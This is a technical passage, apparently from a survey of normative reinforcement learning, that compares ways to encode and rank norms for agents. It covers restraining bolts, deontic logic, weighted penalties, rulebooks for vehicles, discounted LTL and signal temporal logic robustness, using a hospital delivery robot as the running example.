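Leaving discounting aside, the three runs now score 0, −5 and −25, which is the right order. A robot that has just blocked a corridor will clear it if doing so reduces its reward by less than 20. The deadline is essential because if the norm requires only that the robot clear the corridor eventually, and the run has no end, the robot never definitely fails and the penalty never applies. Even with a deadline, discounting encourages the robot to put off the work until the last permitted moment, when the lost time counts for less.

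Neufeld and colleagues tested three sets of norms in the merchant game, training for 5,000 episodes each time. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits.

| Norms | Penalties and refunds | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, give up your goods | −5 and −120 | Gives up its goods in the unavoidable danger area, avoids the other |
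| Do not fell trees, except when you have no wood | −100, with +100 back for the exception | Fells one tree |
| Reach the market before sunset | −50 | Takes a shorter, less profitable route |

The first result matters most because a single LTL specification got that case wrong. Neufeld and colleagues say that it depends on the reset. Without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second danger area as well, because the penalty would apply either way. All three results come from one small game, though, and the researchers found the penalties by trial and error. A penalty also doesn't rule out violations, since an agent that can gain more than 5 points by entering a dangerous area will still enter it. Later "ordered" restraining bolts address this by ranking the norms.

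### Reading duties off a reward

Deontic logic can also be used to work out what duties an existing reward implies. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic. In this logic, an agent "sees to it that" $A$ if it takes an action that guarantees $A$. It ought to see to it that $A$ if every action with the highest expected value guarantees $A$. $A$ can be a statement about probabilities, such as "the chance of passing over the playground is at most a quarter".

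In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, an agent chooses between two actions. The first is worth 7.5 on average. The second leads to another choice, between a good outcome worth 7 for certain and a gamble worth 6.8 on average. The first action is best, so whatever it guarantees is obligatory. If the good outcome is worth 10 instead, the second action becomes best, but the agent still has no duty to bring about the good outcome, because it might choose the gamble after taking that action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add strategic obligations, which are what every optimal policy guarantees if the agent follows it throughout.

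To check a strategic obligation, their program finds an optimal policy, deletes all other actions and passes the result to standard software for verifying probabilities. It assumes there is only one optimal policy and breaks ties if there are several. Each check they list took 21 to 25 seconds on a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions.

Their main example is a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 anywhere else, and it has to avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. The policy with the highest reward has an expected value of 142 and almost never avoids the playground. A second algorithm then adjusts the policy, raising the probability of avoiding the playground when it is below 0.75 and raising the reward otherwise. The adjusted policy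 keeps that probability close to 0.75 and has an expected value of almost 120.

"Obligation" has two meanings in this example. Under the logic's definition, the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground, because the optimal policy does not avoid it. Adjusting the policy cannot create one, because obligations in this sense depend on the reward, which stays the same. The second meaning is the designers' norm that the drone should avoid the playground, which has to come from outside the logic. The logic is useful for detecting that the reward conflicts with this norm.

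The contrary-to-duty check works better than its LTL counterpart in one respect. An optimal policy specifies what to do in every state, including states the agent should have avoided, so the agent's duties remain well defined after a violation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave the drone a high reward at a checkpoint, which created a duty to reach it on the next move with probability at least 0.7. They then forced the drone north, towards the playground, and verified that it now had a duty to return to its starting position with probability at least 0.6, so that it could try again. However, the example is not quite a violation, because a drone that chose the right move and slipped in the wind had already given itself the 70% chance of arriving that the first duty required.

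The hospital could test its robot similarly, by placing it in a blocked corridor and checking whether every optimal policy clears the way. The answer would depend on what the state records. The robot must report a corridor that it blocked itself without permission, but if the state shows only that the corridor is blocked, a robot that caused the blockage has the same duties as one that found it.

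## Trade-offs and priorities between norms

The duty to clear a corridor arises only after the robot has done something wrong, but norms can also conflict when it has done nothing wrong. Suppose porters are pushing a bed down a narrow corridor towards the robot, and the robot can give the patient a metre of space only by backing into the isolation room. It has to break either the distance norm or the isolation norm, and the hospital probably prefers one violation to the other.

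A conjunction of LTL formulas does not help the robot choose between violations. If $c$ means that the robot is within a metre of a patient, the two norms together are $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{isolation} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg c$. If the meeting is unavoidable, every policy scores 0, as with the blocked corridor, so a robot that waits briefly in the isolation room ties with one that drives through it and into the bed. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, point this out and describe a similar problem in deontic logic, where basic principles imply that if two obligations conflict, everything is obligatory. To choose sensibly, the robot needs either a penalty for breaking each norm or an order of importance among the norms.

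### Paying to suspend a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm an LTL formula and a positive weight $w$. At every step, the agent chooses an action and which norms, if any, to suspend. For each suspended norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a penalty of $w$. The automata for the other norms update on the current labels as usual. The agent looks for the policy that minimizes the expected discounted sum of penalties.

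If the robot suspends the isolation norm for the two steps it spends in the room, it incurs a penalty of $w + \gamma w$. The norm applies again as soon as the robot leaves, whereas without the suspension the formula would have stayed false.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200) and do not let humans get injured (40,000). The discount factor was 0.99.

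| Situation | Cost of each option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries in three steps | wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | wait |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the human | vacuum: 200; ignore for one step: at least 5,001 | vacuum |
| Broken glass, and a human who may be on the phone | warn, then leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | warn |

Waiting for the puddle incurs a penalty of $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2$. Ignoring the glass incurs a penalty of 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 times the 0.125 chance that the human walks in. Warning the human incurs a penalty of $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8$ for a probable interruption, and leaving the glass on the floor forever incurs a penalty of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

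The last choice depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a floor that stays dirty forever incurs a total penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and accept the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting the wrongness of later violations is debatable. Averaging the penalty over time would avoid discounting, but then temporary violations would not count at all. The method also requires the transition probabilities in advance, and the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms.

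### Rulebooks for vehicles

A designer who cannot set a numerical penalty for violating each norm may still be able to rank the norms by priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe such a system, which they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule assigns a run the number zero if the run complies, and a larger number the worse the violation. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, which may leave some pairs unranked.

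Under the rulebook, run $x$ is at least as good as run $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, this gives lexicographic priority, so the most important rule on which two runs differ determines which run is better.

In one example, a car comes up behind an obstacle and has four options:

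- **a:** stop behind it.
- **b:** squeeze past it within the lane.
- **c:** cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room.
- **d:** do the same by a longer path.

The top rule is to avoid getting stuck. The next two rules, staying in the lane and leaving enough clearance, are not ranked against each other. Path length comes last. Under this rulebook, a is the worst option and c is better than d, but b is neither better nor worse than c or d. Ranking the lane rule above the clearance rule makes b the best option, and the opposite ranking makes c the best.

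Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change to a rulebook never reverse a strict preference it already implies: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and adding a new rule below all the others. A hospital group could therefore write a short rulebook for all its sites and let each site add detail in these ways. Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier preferences.

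In an experiment with an unavoidable crash, adding a higher-ranked rule changed which vehicle the car hit. By the planner's estimate, two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. With a single rule that measured impact speed in any collision, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake, and hit the oncoming vehicle. When a higher-ranked rule covered collisions that would be the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

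The second rulebook thus makes the car accept a faster crash to avoid being at fault. It would also rank the gentlest bump that is the car's fault as worse than the most violent crash that is someone else's. This ranking is hard to defend as a rule about harm, though it may suit an insurer.

### Formulas with values between 0 and 1

Priorities can also go inside the formula, if formulas have degrees of truth. In ordinary LTL, a robot that clears a corridor after an hour satisfies "eventually" just as well as one that clears it at once. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) lets a formula take any value from 0 to 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. The paper also adds a discounted version of "eventually", written $\mathsf{F}_\eta$. If $\psi$ is simply true or false at each step and first becomes true after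 $i$ steps, $\mathsf{F}_\eta\psi$ has the value $\eta(i)$, where $\eta$ is a function that falls towards 0, such as $0.9^i$.

If the designer may also multiply a formula by a constant, one formula can rank the three outcomes of the corridor norm, which no single LTL formula could do:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{block} \;\lor\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{block} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_\eta\,\mathit{clear})$$

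Let $\mathit{block}$ mark when the robot blocks the corridor. A run where this never happens has value 1. If the robot blocks the corridor and clears it three steps later, the run has value $0.5 \times 0.9^3$, or about 0.36. If the robot blocks the corridor and never clears it, the value is 0.

When norms conflict, a conjunction that takes the lower value depends only on the norm that the robot satisfies worst. Suppose a run scores 0.2 for disinfection and 0.9 for distance from patients. The conjunction scores 0.2, and keeping a perfect distance would not raise it. An average would rise from 0.55 to 0.6, so it allows trade-offs. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) treats "and" and "or" as members of a wider family of operators that also includes the average.

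With exponential discounting, checking whether every run of a system reaches a given value is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL. Allowing multiplication by constants does not change this. But Almagor and colleagues prove that adding averages to the logic makes some questions undecidable, even with only one discounting function.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a similar logic for finite runs to train agents, and its atomic propositions also have degrees of truth. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, "balanced" has the value 1 when the pole is upright and falls steadily to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. An algorithm turns each formula into a monitor that stores running minimums and maximums and gives the agent the formula's current value as a reward at every step.

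They compared these monitors with true-or-false monitors and with hand-written rewards in 12 standard environments. They measured success by a task-completion score that was averaged over training and hidden from the agents.

| Environment | True-or-false monitor | Monitor with degrees | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 4.84% | 94.77% | 99.07% |
| Pendulum | 45.03% | 72.11% | 74.39% |
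| Frozen Lake (cross ice with holes) | 62.16% | 58.96% | 58.86% |
| Conveyor Belt (a safety test) | 27.1% | 28.70% | 60.96% |

The monitors with degrees scored higher than the true-or-false ones in 11 environments, but not in Frozen Lake. Adalat and Belardinelli nevertheless write that their monitors consistently match or outperform the others. They explain that on small grids a distance measure can mislead the agent because it ignores obstacles. In the three environments designed to test safety, the gain was less than two percentage points. The experiments are therefore good evidence that degrees help agents learn control tasks, but weak evidence that they help agents handle competing norms.

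Adalat and Belardinelli treat safety norms separately. Once the agent violates one, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run and blocks all other rewards. This is not quite strict priority, because a robot that breaks a safety norm loses only the rewards it would still have earned. Near the end of a shift, it loses very little unless the fixed penalty is large.

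### What a weighted sum cannot rank

Suppose each norm has its own Markov reward, and the hospital has some rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on all of them. Skalse and Abate prove that one Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking is the same as that of a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_kR_k(s,a)$$

The new reward must use the same states, transition probabilities and discount factor as the old ones. The proof represents each policy by the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The return on any Markov reward is a linear function of these numbers. If two policies have equal returns on all $k$ norms, the hospital's rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must do so too. The single reward's return therefore depends only on the $k$ returns, and because all these returns are linear in the same numbers,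 it must be a weighted sum of the $k$ returns plus a constant.

Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member's expected utility is the same under both, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi considered every lottery over finitely many outcomes. In reinforcement learning, there can be infinitely many runs, and only the lotteries that some policy can produce are available, so the new theorem needed its own proof.

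Many natural rules for trading off norms are not weighted sums. Suppose the robot makes one delivery per step, to either of two wards, and a separate reward counts the deliveries to each ward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, always serving ward A gives expected returns of 10 and 0, always serving ward B gives 0 and 10, and tossing a coin each time gives 5 and 5. A hospital that judges a policy by the worse-served ward ranks the coin toss first. Under a weighted sum, the coin toss scores halfway between the other two policies, so it cannot beat both.

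The same three policies rule out a threshold objective. If each ward needs a return of at least 4, the coin toss meets two thresholds and the other policies each meet one. Skalse and Abate show that worst-case and threshold objectives fail except in degenerate cases, such as when one ward is always the worse served. They prove the same for objectives that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another.

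### Strict priority as a very large weight

A single reward function also cannot express lexicographic priority, unless the rewards below the top one never make a difference of their own. Designers can still get the right behaviour by giving the more important norm a huge penalty, as they ordinarily do, because they need only the best policy, while the theorem is about the ranking of all policies.

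Let $H(\pi)$ be the expected discounted number of entries into the isolation room under policy $\pi$, and $D(\pi)$ the expected discounted number of deliveries. The hospital ranks policies by $H$, lower being better, and uses $D$ only to break ties. The designer tries to reproduce this with the score

$$D(\pi) - w\,H(\pi)$$

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any Markov reward. Among these policies, let $\delta$ be the gap between the lowest value of $H$ and the next lowest, and let $M$ be the largest difference in $D$ between any two. A policy with more entries than necessary loses at least $w\delta$ and gains at most $M$. So if $w > M/\delta$, the best-scoring policy has the fewest possible entries and, among policies with that many entries, the most deliveries. With $M = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, any weight above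 1,000 is enough. A randomised policy that enters the room too often does no better, because its values of $H$ and $D$ are averages of those of deterministic policies.

However, randomising does spoil the rest of the ranking. Suppose one robot stays on its charger, with $H = 0$ and $D = 0$, while another makes a delivery at every step but enters the isolation room with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the working robot has $D = 10$ and $H = 10\varepsilon$. The hospital ranks the charging robot first for every positive $\varepsilon$. But the charging robot scores zero and the working robot scores $10 - 10w\varepsilon$, which is positive whenever $\varepsilon < 1/w$. With a weight of a million, an entry probability of one in two million puts the working robot ahead. A larger weight lowers the threshold $1/w$ but doesn't remove it.

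The vacuum robot's weights work the same way. The total penalty for a permanently dirty floor is at most 100, so no amount of dirt can justify certain, immediate damage with a penalty of 200. But a 40% chance of that damage has an expected penalty of only 80, so the robot would accept the risk to avoid permanent dirt.

For the two delivery policies, the weighted score seems more sensible than the strict ranking. Any robot that moves has some chance of straying, so under the strict ranking the best policy is to leave the robot on its charger. Treating policies with very small chances of straying as tied would avoid this, but that would be a threshold objective, which a single Markov reward cannot reproduce either.

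### Computing the weights from an order

The bound $M/\delta$ shows that a sufficient weight exists, but it can be far larger than necessary and the designer may not know $M$ or $\delta$. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, compute the smallest adequate weights. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning.) Normative restraining bolts penalise each violation, and their "ordered" version calculates the penalties from a complete ranking of the norms as follows.

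1. Build an automaton for each norm's violation formula and pair the automata with the environment. Each norm now has its own reward of −1 per violation, and the agent's ordinary goal has a separate reward with a fixed weight of 1.
2. Run convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in 2008. Ordinary value iteration works backwards from later states to find the best return from each state. The convex hull version keeps a set of value vectors for each state, and each vector lists a policy's returns on all the objectives. It discards every vector that is not best for any choice of weights.
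3. From the remaining vectors, pick the one with the fewest expected discounted violations of the top norm, then the fewest of the next norm, and so on.
4. Find the penalties $r_1, \dots, r_N$ with the smallest total for which the chosen vector $\mathbf{V}^*$ beats every other vector $\mathbf{V}$ by a small margin $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^* \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V} + \epsilon, \qquad \mathbf{w} = (r_1,\dots,r_N,1)$$

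5. Train the agent on the weighted sum with ordinary Q-learning.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy respecting the order always exists and that every optimal policy for the weighted reward respects it. This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the guarantee covers only optimal policies. If training stops early, an agent that violates the top norm slightly more often may get a higher weighted reward by earning more elsewhere.

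They tested the method on three sets of norms in the merchant game.

| Norms | Computed penalties | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset; with lower priority, stay out of danger | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crosses one dangerous area, avoids the other |
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, give up your goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | Gives up its goods in the unavoidable area, avoids the other |
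| Do not fell trees; after 15 steps, you may if you have no wood | 88.1, with 88.1 back for the exception | Leaves the first tree, fells the second, then stops |

In the first case, when the merchant had only the danger norm, it circled near home until time ran out. When it had both norms, it broke the danger norm once to get to the market, according to Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), the researchers' summary for general readers. It then avoided the second dangerous area, even though the route through that area had more resources.

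The norm with the higher priority has the smaller penalty, probably because a penalty only has to offset what the agent would gain by breaking the norm. The merchant earns its living at the market, so it needs little extra reason to go there, but the resources beyond the second dangerous area give it a strong reason to break the danger norm. The penalties therefore don't show which norm is more important, and a different map would need different penalties.

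For the repair duty, the computed penalties are a little over half the 5 and 120 that the researchers had earlier found by trial and error. The third case uses a separate set of learned values for each norm, so the designer can switch a norm on or off by changing its weight, without running convex hull value iteration again. Switching worked in this case, but the guarantee may not extend to it, because values learned under one set of norms are predictions about an agent that keeps following that set.

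The computation takes a lot of time and memory. The market example took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the number of vectors is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. A floor plan with 400 positions and four moves gives more than $10^{240}$ vectors even before adding the automata, though a real problem would probably need far fewer. Value iteration also normally requires the transition probabilities, which Q-learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

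### Whether human norms have exchange rates

Whether to rank norms in a strict order or give them numerical weights depends partly on the norms. With a strict order, the hospital doesn't have to say how many late deliveries equal one infection. A strict order also protects important norms from mistakes in lower-ranked ones. Censi and colleagues let cars learn some minor rules, such as how much room to leave around obstacles, from local driving data. They argue that even malicious data could not compromise safety, because the safety rules rank higher.

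The case for using weights is that people routinely accept small risks to important things. A hospital that uses the robot has accepted some chance that it will stray into the isolation room, in exchange for deliveries. If the hospital's choices also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and depend only on the expected return for each norm, Harsanyi's argument suggests that some set of weights describes them. But weights allow many small harms to add up to a large one. Some people would deny that any number of late linen deliveries could justify infecting a patient, yet in a weighted sum without a discount, enough late deliveries must eventually outweigh the infection.

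Norms may also be incommensurable, which means that when they conflict, neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Suppose the hospital cannot decide between a route that wakes sleeping patients and a route that delivers a drug ten minutes late. If the two were equally good, making the late route one minute faster would make it the better choice. If the hospital still cannot decide after that improvement, the routes were not equally good.

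Rulebooks can represent this pattern. In the driving example, b was neither better nor worse than c or d, although c was better than d. A numerical score cannot represent this, because giving b the same score as both c and d would make c and d equal. A designer who uses a reward must therefore remove the incommensurability by scoring b above or below at least one of them.

The robot still has to take one of the routes. Censi and colleagues regard gaps in the order as freedom for the engineers, who add priorities until the planner has a complete order. A more cautious approach is to compute several policies that no other policy beats on every norm, and let the hospital staff choose after seeing what each one involves. Skalse and Abate mention such methods but study only the problem of finding a single policy.

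Combining a priority order with weights seems closest to how people treat norms. Such a system can rank safety above comfort and still trade one comfort rule against another by weight. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ordered groups.

| Encoding | What the designer has to decide |
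|---|---|
| Weighted violation costs | A price for each norm, what counts as one violation, and how quickly later violations lose importance |
| Rulebook | A measure of violation for each rule, and which pairs of rules to rank |
| Formula with values from 0 to 1 | A common scale for all norms, and whether to combine them by minimum or average |
| Ordered restraining bolts | A complete order of the norms, and a reward for the agent's ordinary goal |

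Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. A priority ordering suits regulation better than weights do, because a regulator can write one ordering that applies in every city, while the merchant's penalties depended on its map.

However, even after ranking the norms, engineers must decide how to measure violations of each one. Censi and colleagues show that they can measure a speed-limit violation by whether the car ever exceeded the limit, by how long it did so, or by that duration multiplied by the excess speed. If the hospital's top rule counts only whether the robot entered the isolation room, lower-ranked norms determine how long it stays once inside. If the rule counts the time spent inside, the robot has to leave as soon as it can.

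## Signal temporal logic: distance from violation as a graded reward

Censi and colleagues left engineers to choose how to measure a violation. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, comes with a measure called robustness. STL formulas describe real-valued signals such as distance and speed, and their temporal operators can carry time bounds. Robustness gives each run a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The number's magnitude grows with the run's distance from the boundary between satisfaction and violation.

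STL formulas start from predicates of the form $f(s) \ge c$, such as "the distance to the nearest patient is at least 1 metre". Write $\rho(\varphi,t)$ for the robustness of $\varphi$ from time $t$ on. The rules are recursive:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(f \ge c,\,t) &= f(s_t) - c\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
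\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\,t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(\mathsf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\mathsf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}$$

"Until" combines the last two. It takes the best moment for $\psi$, limited by the worst value of $\varphi$ before that moment.

Suppose the hospital robot must stay at least a metre from patients and reach a door within ten seconds, where "reach" means coming within half a metre. With $d$ for the distance to the nearest patient and $g$ for the distance to the door, the formula is

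$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,10]}(d \ge 1)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{F}_{[0,10]}(g \le 0.5)$$

Here is one run, with a reading every two seconds and all distances in metres.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to patient, $d$ | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Margin, $d-1$ | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Distance to door, $g$ | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
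| Margin, $0.5-g$ | −5.5 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

"Always" takes the lowest margin in the second row, 0.2, and "eventually" takes the highest margin in the fourth row, 0.4. "And" takes the lower of these two values, so the run scores 0.2. If the robot had passed the patient at 0.9 metres, the run would have scored −0.1.

The robustness of 0.2 means that the run still complies if the true distances differ from the measured ones by less than 20 centimetres. Robustness measures how much the signal can be disturbed without changing the verdict, not how well or badly the robot kept the norm. Most of the trouble with robustness as a reward comes from treating it as a measure of how well the norm was kept.

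### One close pass against a whole shift too close

Two robots each work a shift of 5,000 steps and are scored on the distance norm alone. The first comes within 0.95 metres of a patient for one step and otherwise stays 2 metres away. The second spends every step at 0.96 metres. The minimum is −0.05 for the first shift and −0.04 for the second, so the second ranks higher. This is correct as a measure of disturbance, because adding 4 centimetres of distance at every step would repair the second shift but not the first. But it makes no sense as a ranking of the robots, since the second violates the norm at every step and the first only once.

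The obvious fix is to average over time. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta proposed a version of robustness based on arithmetic and geometric means in 2019, and one based on generalised means in 2024. A plain average of the margins, however, would give the first shift a score of about +1, even though the robot broke the norm. If we average only the shortfalls, the first shift scores −0.00001, the second scores −0.04, and only a compliant shift scores zero. But this average no longer singles out the worst case, which for collisions is what the hospital cares about most. Touching a patient for one step, a shortfall of a full metre, counts the same as spending 25 steps at a distance of 0.96 metres.

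Smoothing is a subtler repair, and researchers mostly adopted it for another reason. An exact minimum depends on a single instant, so small improvements at other instants leave the score unchanged and a learning algorithm gets no guidance from them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, replace the minimum of $n$ margins, $x_1$ to $x_n$, with the standard approximation

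$$-\,\frac{\log\big(e^{-\beta x_1}+e^{-\beta x_2}+\dots+e^{-\beta x_n}\big)}{\beta}$$

which falls below the true minimum by at most $(\log n)/\beta$. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) reports that a smoothed score of this general kind keeps similar guarantees to the original and speeds up learning considerably.

The gap between the smooth and the true minimum grows with the number of bad instants, so the smooth minimum also depends on how often they occur. The next table shows the formula's results for the two shifts and for a third, in which the robot complies by staying at 1.08 metres throughout.

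| Shift | Exact minimum | Smooth, $\beta=1000$ | Smooth, $\beta=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.95 m, otherwise 2 m | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| Every step at 0.96 m | −0.040 | −0.049 | −0.125 |
| Every step at 1.08 m | +0.080 | +0.071 | −0.005 |

At $\beta = 100$ the constant offender ranks last, but the compliant shift gets a negative score. At $\beta = 1000$ the signs are correct, but the earlier ranking returns. The same term causes both effects, so a designer who wants repetition to count has to accept negative scores for some compliant runs. For "eventually", the smooth maximum is too high instead of too low, so a robot that loiters just short of the door can score above zero without reaching it.

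### Mixed units

An STL score for meeting a deadline doesn't measure how late the robot is. If the robot is 0.7 metres from the door at the ten-second deadline, it scores −0.2, whether it arrives a moment later or breaks down and never arrives. A designer could record the arrival time $T$ as a signal and use $10 - T$ as the margin, but then the minimum that STL takes over combined requirements would compare metres with seconds.

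Suppose the specification requires staying at least 1 metre from a patient and arriving within 10 seconds. Run A passes the patient at 0.8 metres and arrives after 9 seconds, while run B keeps 1.2 metres away and arrives after 10.5 seconds. A's worst margin is −0.2 metres and B's is −0.5 seconds, so A ranks higher. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, A's worst margin becomes −20 and B ranks higher, so the ranking depends on the engineer's choice of units.

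This happens in published work. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, balance a pole on a cart under the formula

$$\mathsf{G}\,\big(|x| < 0.1 \;\wedge\; |\theta| < 12^\circ\big)$$

where $x$ is the cart's position and $\theta$ the pole's angle. As they note, the score can't exceed 0.1, because the position margin caps it. It follows that with the cart in the centre, the angle has no effect on the score until the pole leans more than 11.9 degrees. Had they measured the angle in radians, it would have started to matter at about 6.3 degrees. No harm came of it. Their controller predicts the results of many action sequences with a learned model and picks the sequence with the best robustness, and it consistently kept the pole up for all 200 steps of the standard test. With two norms that really pull against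 each other, the choice of units would decide which one gives way.

Weighted STL lets the designer attach a weight to each part of a formula. Multiplying a margin by a positive weight never changes its sign, so the weights can change how runs rank but not whether each run passes. The designer has to decide how many seconds of lateness are as bad as ten centimetres of crowding, a comparison that a priority order avoided. If the hospital multiplies the patient margin by 10 because patients matter most, a shortfall of 0.2 becomes −2 and dominates the score, as intended. But a positive margin of 0.2 also becomes +2, so the minimum is less likely to reflect how close the robot is to the limit. Fixing this would require different weights for positive and negative margins.

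Temporal robustness, which Wang and colleagues make learnable, also grades lateness. It measures how far the whole run could shift in time before the verdict changed. A robot that reaches the door at 9 seconds could arrive one second later and still comply, so it scores one second. This score ignores distance, however. A robot that stays 1.01 metres from every patient could shift by any amount without breaking the distance norm, so the score does not reflect its one-centimetre margin. Wang and colleagues therefore also define a combined score, the worst ordinary robustness over all delays up to a limit $\delta$. The designer has to choose $\delta$, and the learner has to store $\delta$ more steps of the past.

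### Margin that the norm does not require

The norm requires the robot to keep at least one metre away. Robustness ranks a robot that keeps three metres away above one that keeps 1.2 metres away, other things being equal, though both comply fully. A little extra margin is useful when sensors are noisy, but two extra metres may mean that the robot stays close to the wall or waits for an empty corridor.

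Rewarding extra margin is a bigger problem when the agent maximises its average score over runs. Suppose one policy complies on 90% of runs, scoring +0.1, and fails on 10%, scoring −0.2. Another complies on half its runs, scoring +1.0, and fails on the rest, scoring −0.5. The agent would choose the second policy because its average is higher (0.25 versus 0.07), even though it fails five times as often.

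$$0.9(0.1)+0.1(-0.2)=0.07 \qquad\qquad 0.5(1.0)+0.5(-0.5)=0.25$$

The second policy scores higher, although it breaks the norm five times as often. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) treats maximising the probability of compliance and maximising expected robustness as two separate problems. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) does not maximise expected robustness, because doing so can favour policies that score very well on a few runs but often violate the formula.

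Clipping the margin from above solves much of this problem. With a cap at +0.1, the first policy still averages 0.07, while the second drops to $0.5(0.1)+0.5(-0.5) = -0.2$. The cap discards information about how much noise beyond 10 centimetres a run could withstand, and the designer has to decide how much buffer to reward. With a cap at zero, a robot that passes at exactly one metre would score the same as one that stays farther away. Clipping from below does more harm, because a robot ten metres from the door would then score the same as one three metres away, and the reward would not guide it closer.

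Even a capped average can rank a policy that fails more often above one that fails less often. Suppose one policy fails on 10% of runs by 2 metres, another fails on 40% by 5 centimetres, and both score +0.1 on their other runs. Their averages are −0.11 and +0.04. This ranking seems defensible because the second policy's failures are trivial, but whether it is right depends on whether the hospital wants few violations or mild ones, which can't be determined from robustness scores.

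### Distance that ignores movement

A robot 1.2 metres from a patient gets the same margin whether it is driving towards the patient or away. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, replace the margin with a forecast. They estimate the probability $P$ that a predicate will keep its present truth value, averaged over the next 1.5 seconds, and rescale it. If the predicate is true now, the score is

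$$\frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

where $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest such probabilities in a set of recorded traffic. If the predicate is false, the score is minus the corresponding fraction. For "the two cars share a lane", the recorded range was 0.1935 to 0.9933. A car with $P = 0.6$ would therefore score about 0.51. Every predicate ends up between −1 and 1, which also removes the problem of units.

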